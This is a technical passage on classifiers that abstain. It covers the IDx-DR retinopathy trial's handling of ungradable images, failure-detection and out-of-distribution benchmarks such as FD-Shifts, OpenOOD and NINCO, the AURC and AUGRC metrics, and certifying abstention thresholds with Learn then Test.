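IDx-DR was the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration authorized in any field of medicine. "Autonomous" means that no doctor has to check its answer. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial behind that decision. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, and the company that makes IDx-DR funded it. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye before and had four hours of training.

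The system needs four pictures, two of each eye. Separate detectors check whether they show the right area of the retina and whether the focus, colour balance and exposure are good enough. Within seconds, the operator learns whether the set is acceptable and, if not, whether the problem is the area shown or the image quality.

1. The operator makes up to three attempts without eye drops.
2. If all three fail, the operator dilates the pupils, waiting until they reach 5 millimetres or 30 minutes have passed.
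3. The operator makes up to three more attempts.
4. If these fail too, the result is "insufficient quality".

Of the 852 participants with an expert reading for comparison, 819 (96.1%) got a result from the system. The table shows how they got those results. The counts are approximate because they come from the trial's rounded percentages.

| Stage | New results | Total with a result |
|---|---|---|
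| First attempt | 530 | 62% |
| Two more attempts without drops | 96 | 73% |
| Up to three attempts with drops | 193 | 96% |

A benchmark using only the first set of pictures would have put coverage at 62%. Without eye drops, the system would have failed on about 27% of participants. This makes the Thai rejection rate look less surprising, although that rate is a share of images rather than people.

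Repeating the photographs under the same conditions helped only 30% of the people whose first attempt had failed. Dilating the pupils then helped 85% of the rest. Certified photographers using dilating drops and a wide-field camera took pictures that experts could grade even for the 33 people without a result from IDx-DR.

Retakes also change the best threshold. Suppose an error costs 1, a referral 0.2 and a retake 0.02, and the classifier is wrong on 10% of good photographs. If 85% of retakes succeed and the clinic refers the remaining patients, asking for a retake has an expected cost of

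$$0.02 + 0.85\times0.10 + 0.15\times0.2 = 0.135.$$

The clinic should then ask for a new picture whenever the chance of an error on the current one is above 13.5%. If it could only refer the patient, the threshold would be 20%. A good chance of getting a better picture justifies the lower threshold. If only 30% of retakes succeed, the threshold rises to 19%, and a retake is hardly better than an immediate referral.

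### Counting the patients without a result

The usual measures of a screening test are sensitivity, the share of people with the disease that it detects, and specificity, the share of people without the disease that it clears. IDx-DR, which screens for "more than mild" retinopathy or swelling at the centre of the retina, detected 173 of 198 people with the disease and cleared 556 of 621 without it. Those figures exclude the 33 people without a result, ten of whom had the disease.

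| Treatment of the 33 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 173/198 = 87.4% | 556/621 = 89.5% |
| Counted as failures | 173/208 = 83.2% | 556/644 = 86.3% |
| All referred to an eye doctor | 183/208 = 88.0% | 556/644 = 86.3% |

Counting unreadable cases as failures lowers sensitivity by about four percentage points, to just below the trial's 85% endpoint. It would probably still have passed the statistical test, which only had to rule out a sensitivity of 75% or less. (The paper's own worst-case sensitivity, 80.7%, answers a different question. It concerns 40 other participants who had no complete expert reading.)

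In the last row, the clinic refers all patients it can't photograph. If they all keep their appointments, sensitivity is slightly higher than in the first row, but 23 of them are referred needlessly. If none of them goes, sensitivity falls back to 83.2%.

The effect is small here because few people went without a result. Suppose a system has the same 87.4% sensitivity on readable pictures but gives no result for a fifth of patients with the disease and a fifth of those without it. It would detect only about 70% of the people with the disease. A sensitivity figure is therefore hard to interpret without the share of patients who got no result. Even so, Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026) summarizes the trial by its sensitivity and specificity.

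An almost identical version of IDx-DR had a higher sensitivity on a laboratory dataset (97%) than the system had in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the trial's stricter comparison, in which the experts had wide-field stereo photographs taken by experienced photographers, while the system had pictures taken by newly trained staff.

### Refusal rates in recent studies

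Recent studies report very different refusal rates, even within India. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025) tested Google's ARDA system on one image from each of 4,537 patients at 45 sites. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) tested a different system on 686 eyes at a community health centre.

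| | Software refused | Experts refused |
|---|---|---|
| ARDA, 45 sites | 947 (20.9%) | 596 (13.1%) |
| Other system, one health centre | 4 (0.6%) | 50 (7.3%) |

ARDA refused at least 351 images that the experts could grade, more than a third of all its refusals. This is weaker evidence that the refusal rule is bad than it seems, because the classifier can misgrade an image that is clear enough for an expert.

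The system at the health centre made the opposite mistake and refused too few eyes. It refused only four, all among the 50 that the experts couldn't grade. It gave an answer on the other 46, including all 21 that had cataract, a clouding of the eye's lens. A clinic that judged the two systems only by the number of interruptions would have preferred this one to ARDA.

Experts aren't a fixed standard either. In *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading* (2025), a small study in Oslo, human graders and the EyeArt system both rejected the images of two people. The graders alone rejected those of three others, and EyeArt alone rejected those of another two. Definitions of an ungradable image also differ. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (2026) counts an image as ungradable even if only one of its two quality graders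 rejects it. If each grader rejects 10% of images and both reject the same 5%, this definition gives a rate of 15%.

Automatic quality scores also vary in how closely they match expert ratings. *The German National Cohort* (2026) compared four of them with the average ratings of five experts on 100 retinal photographs. The rank correlations ranged from 0.54 to 0.89, so the choice of score could change which patients a clinic turns away.

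The photographer and the setting may matter as much as the software. In a Temple study reported in The Hospitalist, 42.5% of photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics. Medical assistants took the pictures in primary care, while the specialty clinics had a trained photographer. The patients may also have differed.

At the other extreme, *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* (2025) excluded only 4 of 1,996 images, or 0.2%, all because of cataract. The clinic used no eye drops but kept the lighting the same throughout. The IDx-DR trial used the same camera model, a Topcon NW400, but more than a third of its participants needed a second attempt. The difference must come from something other than the camera model, possibly the patients, the operators or the strictness of the quality check.

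### Who goes without an answer

Refusals are more common in some groups of patients than in others. In the IDx-DR trial, 73 of the 892 people who completed the procedures were left out of the main analysis. The table gives the share of each group that was left out, calculated from the trial's counts.

| Group | Left out of the analysis |
|---|---|
| Cloudy lens, or lens impossible to grade | 35 of 120 (29%) |
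| Clear or artificial lens | 38 of 772 (5%) |
| Aged 65 or over | 35 of 288 (12%) |
| Under 65 | 38 of 604 (6%) |
| Black | 34 of 265 (13%) |
| White | 34 of 557 (6%) |

Only 33 of the 73 dropped out because the software rejected their pictures. The other 40 had no complete expert reading, so rejection rates can't be calculated from the table. But the difference by lens fits another finding from the trial, that patients with cataracts needed more attempts and more often needed eye drops. In the review of several countries' experience, six studies also reported cataract or other clouding as a problem.

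Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference in race between the people they analysed and those they left out, but their counts for Black and white participants appear to show one. A gap this large would arise by chance in only about one in a thousand trials. The gap could still reflect age, cataract or problems at particular sites, which the published counts don't separate.

A single refusal rate can hide differences by age, lens and site, much as average accuracy can hide errors on rare classes. A clinic could record refusals separately for each, along with how many patients later attended their appointments. Recording the reason for each refusal would also help. If the room is too bright or the pupil too small, the clinic can change the lighting or use drops, and the patient may not need to travel to an appointment.

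When a dense cataract makes a photograph unreadable, another photograph will probably fail for the same reason. *Impact of targeted diabetic retinopathy training for graders in Vietnam* recommends sending these patients to an eye clinic for assessment and any treatment they need. The referral is worthwhile even if the retina is healthy, because the cataract may need treatment.

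## Testing each kind of input separately

When a test of confidence scores pools different kinds of input into one figure, it can hide poor performance on one of them. Similarly, a clinic that counts only its total refusals can't tell whether cataracts or bad lighting caused them. Suppose a test for the garden camera contains 10,000 foreign pictures, of which 9,000 are easy (footballs on the lawn) and 1,000 are hard (goats). If the system rejects 99% of the footballs and 60% of the goats, it rejects 8,910 + 600 = 9,510 pictures. Its overall detection rate is 95.1%, but it labels 400 goats as garden animals.

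With 1,000 footballs and 9,000 goats, the same system would score 63.9%. Pooling can also hide worse performance on one kind of input. On the original mix, a second system that rejects 99.5% of the footballs and 57% of the goats has an overall rate of 95.25%, slightly higher than the first system's, although it misses 30 more goats.

Separate results for each kind of input are realistic only if the same threshold applies to all of them. No one knows in advance whether a camera's next picture will be rare, noisy or unfamiliar, so the threshold can't be changed to suit it. The tester should choose one threshold on ordinary images and keep it for all the other tests.

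### FD-Shifts and the softmax baseline

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, introduced FD-Shifts, a benchmark that tests confidence scores on several kinds of input side by side. They argue that four research fields all try to catch a classifier's mistakes but test their methods in incompatible ways. The usual OOD detection tests ignore the classifier's errors on known classes. Studies of misclassification mostly use AUROC, which can rise when a training method adds errors that are easy to detect.

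FD-Shifts uses six image collections, including tumour slides from Camelyon17 and camera-trap photographs. It has four kinds of test:

- ordinary test images from the same source as the training images;
- known classes with unfamiliar members or from unfamiliar places, such as a kind of ape that was missing from the training pictures of apes;
- the 15 standard corruptions at five severities;
- unseen classes, some similar to the known ones and some very different.

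Jaeger and colleagues measure all of these by AURC. In the tests on unseen classes, they leave out the known images that the classifier gets wrong, so the result depends on how well the score separates images of unseen classes from known images that the classifier gets right.

The table shows some of their CIFAR-100 results. The convolutional network was trained only on CIFAR-100, while the vision transformer was pretrained on ImageNet. Lower figures are better, and only figures for the same network in the same row are comparable.

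| Test | Convolutional, top softmax | Convolutional, largest logit | Transformer, top softmax | Transformer, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 0.070 | 0.088 | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| Unfamiliar subclasses | 0.230 | 0.233 | 0.070 | 0.158 |
| Corruptions | 0.289 | 0.312 | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 0.312 | 0.318 | 0.238 | 0.219 |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 0.321 | 0.270 | 0.255 | 0.222 |
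| House numbers | 0.533 | 0.544 | 0.456 | 0.470 |

Someone who tested the transformer only on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs from ImageNet, would choose Mahalanobis distance, but that choice more than doubles the AURC on unfamiliar subclasses.

No published method that Jaeger and colleagues tested beat the softmax baseline on every kind of failure in the benchmark. A softmax score was best or nearly best on every ordinary test set and every shift except unseen classes. This was sometimes the plain score and sometimes an average over 50 passes with random parts of the network switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout.

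Results for unseen classes are mixed. Jaeger and colleagues write that the advantage of OOD scores largely disappears when the new classes resemble the known ones, but in their table Mahalanobis distance has a lower (better) AURC than the softmax on CIFAR-10. On unseen species in camera-trap photographs, its AURC was much worse than the softmax's, at 0.360 against 0.267. The transformer had also already been trained on the TinyImageNet classes, because its pretraining data, ImageNet, includes them.

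The ranking of two methods can depend on the measure. ConfidNet had a better AUROC than softmax with dropout on the CIFAR sets. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and it had the better AURC on CIFAR-100, at 0.067 compared with 0.073 for ConfidNet.

Expected entropy, a measure of uncertainty that should in theory detect ambiguous images, did better on ordinary test images. Mutual information, another measure, is high when the 50 dropout passes disagree and should in theory detect unfamiliar images, but it did not do better under shifts.

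Jaeger and colleagues also found a rounding error that can make the softmax look worse than it is. Computers usually store these probabilities with 32 bits, which rounds anything within about 0.00000003 of 1 to exactly 1. This happened to 82% of the transformer's top probabilities on CIFAR-10, so those images all tied for the highest confidence. With 64 bits, the AUROC for finding errors rose from 85.9% to 94.9%. Any comparison with the softmax baseline should therefore use 64 bits or apply temperature scaling before the softmax.

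FD-Shifts still pools some results, averaging its corruption results over all five severities. Its subclass tests are the closest it has to a test of outliers such as the hairless cat, and it has no separate tests for ambiguous images or rare classes.

### What OpenOOD and its successors changed

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) focuses on unseen classes and tests nearly 40 methods. It reports near and far foreign sets separately and averages the AUROC over the sets in each group, so a large set doesn't outweigh a small one. The table shows four of the scores, in percent. ASH deletes most of the smaller feature values before computing its score.

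| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |

No method was best on every test. On outliers far from the training data, ASH scored more than ten points higher than the softmax for ImageNet but lower by about as much for CIFAR-10. Changing the training images sometimes helped more than changing the score. Training with AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each training image, raised the AUROC of ASH on outliers close to the ImageNet training data from 78.2% to 82.2%.

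"Near" and "far" mean different things for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues grouped CIFAR-10's foreign sets by content. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for that, so they called a set near if existing detectors did badly on it. Low scores on ImageNet's near sets therefore follow partly from the definition, and don't show that similarity between classes makes detection hard.

Many detectors have settings to tune, and earlier researchers often tuned them on the test images themselves. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues instead tune on foreign images whose classes don't appear in the test. They also keep the classes of foreign images used in training out of the test, because an overlap in the first version of OpenOOD had turned detection into ordinary classification.

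Another addition, called full-spectrum detection, mixes corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of known classes into the familiar set. A detector that rejects every blurred dog therefore scores lower, and Zhang and colleagues report that this setting is hard for all current methods. But they count a blurred dog as familiar even when the classifier labels it a cat. FD-Shifts would count rejecting that misclassified image as a success, which is the better rule for a system that abstains to avoid errors.

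In 2026, Li, Sha and colleagues brought the classifier's own errors back into OpenOOD with two joint measures, DS-F1 and DS-AURC. One example compares ordinary training with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. On CIFAR-100, CutMix slightly improved accuracy and detected handwritten digits better, but it was worse at ranking the classifier's own errors. Ordinary training scored better on the joint measures. These measures depend on the ratio of known to foreign images, so anyone who uses them should still report the separate results.

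### Known objects in foreign test sets

A test of unseen classes assumes that every class the classifier predicts is wrong. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) checked this assumption for ImageNet by inspecting 400 random images from each of the common foreign sets. The table shows how many contained an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, excluding unclear cases.

| Foreign test set | Images with a known object |
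|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some classes in other datasets overlap with ImageNet classes, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Other classes have no ImageNet equivalent but can include pictures of ImageNet objects. For example, a photograph in the "striped" class of Textures may show a zebra, which is an ImageNet class.

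This contamination limits the score that even a perfect detector can get. If its threshold accepts 95% of images with known objects, it would accept about $0.595 \times 0.95 = 57\%$ of the Places images, and the benchmark would count each of those acceptances as a mistake.

Better classifiers are penalized more when images meant to be unfamiliar also contain known objects. In one picture of a flying fox, a vision transformer recognized the oranges in the background and gave a confident answer, which the benchmark counted as a failure. A weaker ResNet-50 mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so the benchmark credited it with rejecting the image. More than 85% of one strong detector's supposed mistakes on Species were images that contained known objects. Removing such images improved the results of Mahalanobis distance more than those of the softmax on each of the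 four sets shown.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a clean replacement called NINCO, for "No ImageNet Class Objects". It has 5,879 images in 64 classes.

1. They chose candidate classes and checked dictionary definitions and biological classifications for overlap with ImageNet. A northern elephant seal, for instance, isn't a sea lion.
2. They looked at every image themselves, with a transformer's five best guesses on display as a reminder of the 1,000 known classes.
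3. They removed any image with a known object, even a partly visible one, and any doubtful case.
4. They also removed images that didn't show the foreign object, such as pictures of animal tracks.

Even on clean images, many of the eleven detection methods did not consistently beat the top softmax probability across networks. Many, including some that did well on natural photographs, also failed on simple synthetic images that imitate problems such as a broken camera.

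Contaminated test sets are still in use. OpenOOD v1.5 uses NINCO and SSB-hard as its near-OOD sets for ImageNet, so half of each near-OOD score comes from SSB-hard, where about two in five images may belong to an ImageNet class.

### New class or new style?

Foreign images often differ from the training images in style as well as class. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, describes its near sets as differing only in class and its far sets as also having an obviously different style. A detector can therefore do well on a far set by reacting to style alone.

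The test needs all four combinations of class and style to separate the two effects. In this invented example for the garden camera, each cell gives the share of pictures the system rejects.

| | On grass | In snow |
|---|---|---|
| Fox (known) | 10% | 85% |
| Goat (unseen) | 20% | 90% |

In the full table, snow raises the rejection rate by at least 70 points and being a goat raises it by at most 10, so the system mostly detects snow. A test that compared only foxes on grass (10% rejected) with goats in snow (90% rejected) would make it look excellent at detecting goats.

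ImageNet-OOD is meant to hold the style constant for ImageNet. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes it as 31,807 images from 637 new classes in ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes. People then checked the images for known objects. That check is essential because Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in 20% to 53% of the images in five other sets from the same collection. A good test of unseen classes therefore needs clean labels as well as a constant style.

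### AUGRC and the fault in AURC

Most of the results so far use AURC, which gives too much weight to the most confident errors. AUGRC, from Traub and colleagues, corrects this by dividing the number of accepted errors at each coverage by the size of the whole test set, $N$.

An error at rank $t$ then adds $(N-t+1)/N^2$ to AUGRC, so its weight falls by $1/N^2$ with each step down the ranking.

In a test of 10,000 images, AURC counts the most confident error about 14 times as heavily as an error in the middle of the ranking, and AUGRC counts it twice as heavily. (The paper's appendix prints $N-t-1$, which would give the last error a negative weight.)

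Traub and colleagues show the consequences with three rankings of 20 images. The smaller version below has ten images and invented rankings.

| System | Ranks of the errors | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 10 | 0.67 | 0.324 | 0.13 |
| B | 5, 7, 8 | 0.67 | 0.166 | 0.13 |
| C | 4, 6, 7, 8 | 0.63 | 0.256 | 0.19 |

Systems A and B have the same accuracy and the same AUROC, but A's AURC is almost twice as high because of a single error at the top of its confidence ranking. System C makes more errors than A and ranks them worse, yet its AURC is lower. A and B have the same AUGRC, and C has the worst. The normalized AURC doesn't solve this problem, because for a given classifier it is only a rescaled AURC.

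For a large test set, AUGRC depends only on the accuracy $a$ and the AUROC:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac12(1-a)^2.$$

The second term is the AUGRC that would remain if the ranking were perfect. A classifier with an accuracy of 90% and an AUROC of 0.85 has an AUGRC of 0.0185. Raising its AUROC to 0.90 lowers the AUGRC to 0.0140, and raising its accuracy to 92% instead has almost the same effect, lowering the AUGRC to 0.0142.

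AUGRC is the chance that, of two test images drawn at random, the first is misclassified and has a higher score than the second. Traub and colleagues describe it as the chance that both images are misclassified or that one is misclassified and outranks a correctly classified one, but that chance is twice the AUGRC. For example, if every answer is wrong, their chance is 1 and AUGRC is 0.5.

When Traub and colleagues re-evaluated the FD-Shifts results with AUGRC, no score consistently beat the softmax, although dropout improved the softmax in most settings. The benchmark's main finding therefore doesn't depend on the fault in AURC. Someone who already knows the coverage a system will run at doesn't need AURC or AUGRC and can report the selective risk at that coverage.

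### A protocol for each kind

The table sets out a separate test for each kind of input.

| Kind | Test images | Abstaining is right when | Measure | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Ordinary images with many human labels each | People disagree too much for any answer | Expected loss, using the shares of human labels | Clear images, same annotators |
| Outliers | Known classes, graded from typical to very unusual | The answer is wrong | Selective risk and coverage at each grade | Typical images of the same class |
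| Rare classes | The same number of images from every class | The answer is wrong | Error and rejection rate for each class | A common class made rare on purpose |
| Unseen classes | Near and far sets checked by hand | Always | Share rejected in each set | Known classes in the same style |
| New conditions | Labelled images of known classes | The answer is wrong | Errors prevented and correct answers lost | The same classes under old conditions |
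| Noise | The same images at several severities | The answer is wrong | Total loss at each severity, with and without denoising | The clean originals |

### Ambiguous images and outliers

If an ambiguous picture has only one label, a system that answers "fox" gets full credit or none, largely by luck. With labels from several annotators, the tester can set the loss for each answer to the share of annotators who disagree with it. If six out of ten annotators say "fox" and four say "dog", answering "fox" has a loss of 0.4, while abstaining at $c=0.1$ has a loss of 0.1.

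Ten labels can settle whether the classifier should abstain, unless agreement is close to the 90% that Chow's rule requires at this $c$. If six of ten annotators say "fox", the share among all annotators plausibly lies between 26% and 88%, so the whole range is below 90% and the classifier should abstain. If nine of ten say it, the range is 56% to nearly 100%, which includes 90%, so the tester needs more labels.

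The same annotators should also label some clear pictures, to show how much of their disagreement comes from carelessness rather than ambiguity. They may all make the same mistake, so if a sharper photograph of the same animal exists, its label is better evidence than their vote.

If people disagree about what an outlier shows, the picture belongs in the test of ambiguous images. People should also rate how typical each picture is, because a network that mistakes a hairless cat for a dog may also rate the picture as typical.

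A tester can also grade outliers by controlling the training data. For example, the tester can train one classifier with no pictures of hairless cats and three others with 10, 100 and 1,000, then test all four on the same new pictures. If errors and abstentions fall as the number rises, unfamiliarity caused them. FD-Shifts tests only subclasses that are missing from the training data altogether.

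### Rare and unseen classes

Each rare class needs both an error rate for answered images and a rejection rate, because a classifier can lower its balanced error by rejecting nearly every badger. Badgers may also be hard to recognize for reasons other than rarity, such as being active at night. To test whether rarity is the cause, the tester can retrain the classifier with only a dozen pictures of a common class, such as hedgehogs. If the rejection rate for hedgehogs then rises from 10% to 50%, scarcity caused the increase.

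A classifier should abstain on images from unseen classes, even when its guess seems sensible, such as "dog" for a wolf. Reporting a separate result for each unseen class is better than reporting one for each test set, and NINCO's 64 classes make this possible. The tester should choose all settings using unseen classes that are not in the test, as OpenOOD v1.5 does. To measure the effect of style, the tester can add images of animals from known classes, photographed in the same places as the unseen ones.

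### New conditions and noise

A test on images from new conditions has to count rejected correct answers as losses. In the earlier example of 100 snowy pictures, a detector that rejects all of them prevents 8 errors but loses 92 correct answers. The best comparison uses photographs of the same animals before and after the snowfall, because that keeps the mix of easy and hard animals the same.

The tester should report noise results separately for each severity, because an average over five levels can combine excellent results on light static with useless ones on heavy static. OpenOOD v1.5 also mixes all severities in its full-spectrum test. The tester should mark the pictures that people can no longer identify, since a low error rate on those may only reflect lucky guesses.

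Denoising can increase the number of correct answers and still make the system worse. In this invented example, the system processes 1,000 noisy pictures with and without denoising, at one noise severity and with the same threshold. An error has a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of 0.1.

| | Answers | Correct | Errors | Abstentions | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without denoising | 400 | 380 | 20 | 600 | 80 |
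| With denoising | 700 | 637 | 63 | 300 | 93 |

Denoising adds 257 correct answers, but it also increases the total loss and raises the selective risk from 5% to 9%. A stricter threshold for denoised pictures might reverse the result, so the tester should compare the two versions again after setting a threshold for each. Running the denoiser on clean pictures as well shows how much harm it does there.

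### Certifying a threshold

A classifier with an observed error rate of 3% on a small test may have a true rate of 6%. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes how to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. The user picks a maximum error rate $\alpha$ for the inputs the classifier answers and a small chance $\delta$ that the procedure fails.

For each candidate threshold, the procedure takes the $n$ labelled images that the system would answer and counts the errors, $k$. If the true error rate were exactly $\alpha$, the chance of seeing $k$ errors or fewer would be

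$$p = \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{n-i}.$$

This is the exact binomial bound. A small $p$ means so few errors would be unlikely if the true error rate were $\alpha$ or higher. The procedure starts with the strictest threshold and lowers it until $p$ exceeds $\delta$, then keeps the last threshold that passed. Here is an invented run with $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 5%.

| Threshold | Answers | Errors | Observed error rate | $p$ |
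|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0.006 |
| 0.90 | 160 | 3 | 1.9% | 0.039 |
| 0.85 | 220 | 8 | 3.6% | 0.225 |

The result is a threshold of 0.90. At 0.85 the observed error rate is still below 5%, but a system with a true error rate of 5% could easily make only eight errors in 220 answers by chance.

Testing many thresholds normally raises the chance of a false pass. Testing them in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure avoids this, as long as the user chooses the order before looking at the labels. The simplest alternative, the Bonferroni correction, divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. With 1,000 thresholds, even a system that makes no errors would need 194 answers instead of 59 to get its error bound below 5%.

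The number 59 is the same as in the hospital's check of accepted slides. One error raises the requirement to 93 answers, and two raise it to 124. For rare classes these numbers are hard to reach. If the system answers 20 badger pictures and gets all of them right, the bound on its error rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/20} = 13.9\%.$$

The count includes only pictures the system answers. A system that rejects 60% of badgers would need about 148 badger pictures to produce 59 answers. Pooling ten rare classes with 20 correct answers each would give a bound of 1.5% on the group's overall error rate, but one class could still have a much higher error rate.

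The chance of a false guarantee also grows with the number of guarantees. If a user certifies six kinds of input at 95% confidence each, the chance that at least one guarantee is false can be as high as 30%. To be 95% confident in all six together, the user needs 94 error-free answers for each kind.

Angelopoulos and colleagues apply the method to ImageNet, with the top softmax probability as the score. They use 5,000 labelled images to choose the threshold and 45,000 to check it, with a maximum error rate of 15% and a $\delta$ of 10%. They consider thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001, excluding any at which the classifier would answer fewer than 25 images. They repeat the experiment on 100 random splits of the data because the guarantee concerns the choice of calibration images. The chosen threshold should have a true error rate above 15% for at most about one calibration set in ten.

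They also certify two thresholds together on CIFAR-10. The system first decides whether an image is foreign and, if not, returns a set of labels. The procedure limits the share of known images rejected to 5% and the share of label sets missing the right answer to 1%. The system rejected more than 99% of shrunken ImageNet pictures, but the guarantee doesn't cover that figure because it applies only to images like those in the calibration set.

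Every result in this part requires the calibration images to be independent samples from the source that the system will face. A threshold certified on summer images has no guarantee on images with snow. If the user can sample the new conditions, the remedy is again to label new images and repeat the procedure.

Unseen classes are harder to test because the user can't sample them in advance. If the camera rejects 59 out of 59 goats, the user can be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than 5% of similar goats, but can't be sure how it handles sheep. Bitterwolf and colleagues note the same problem with choosing classes for NINCO, since nobody can draw a random sample of everything a classifier might encounter.
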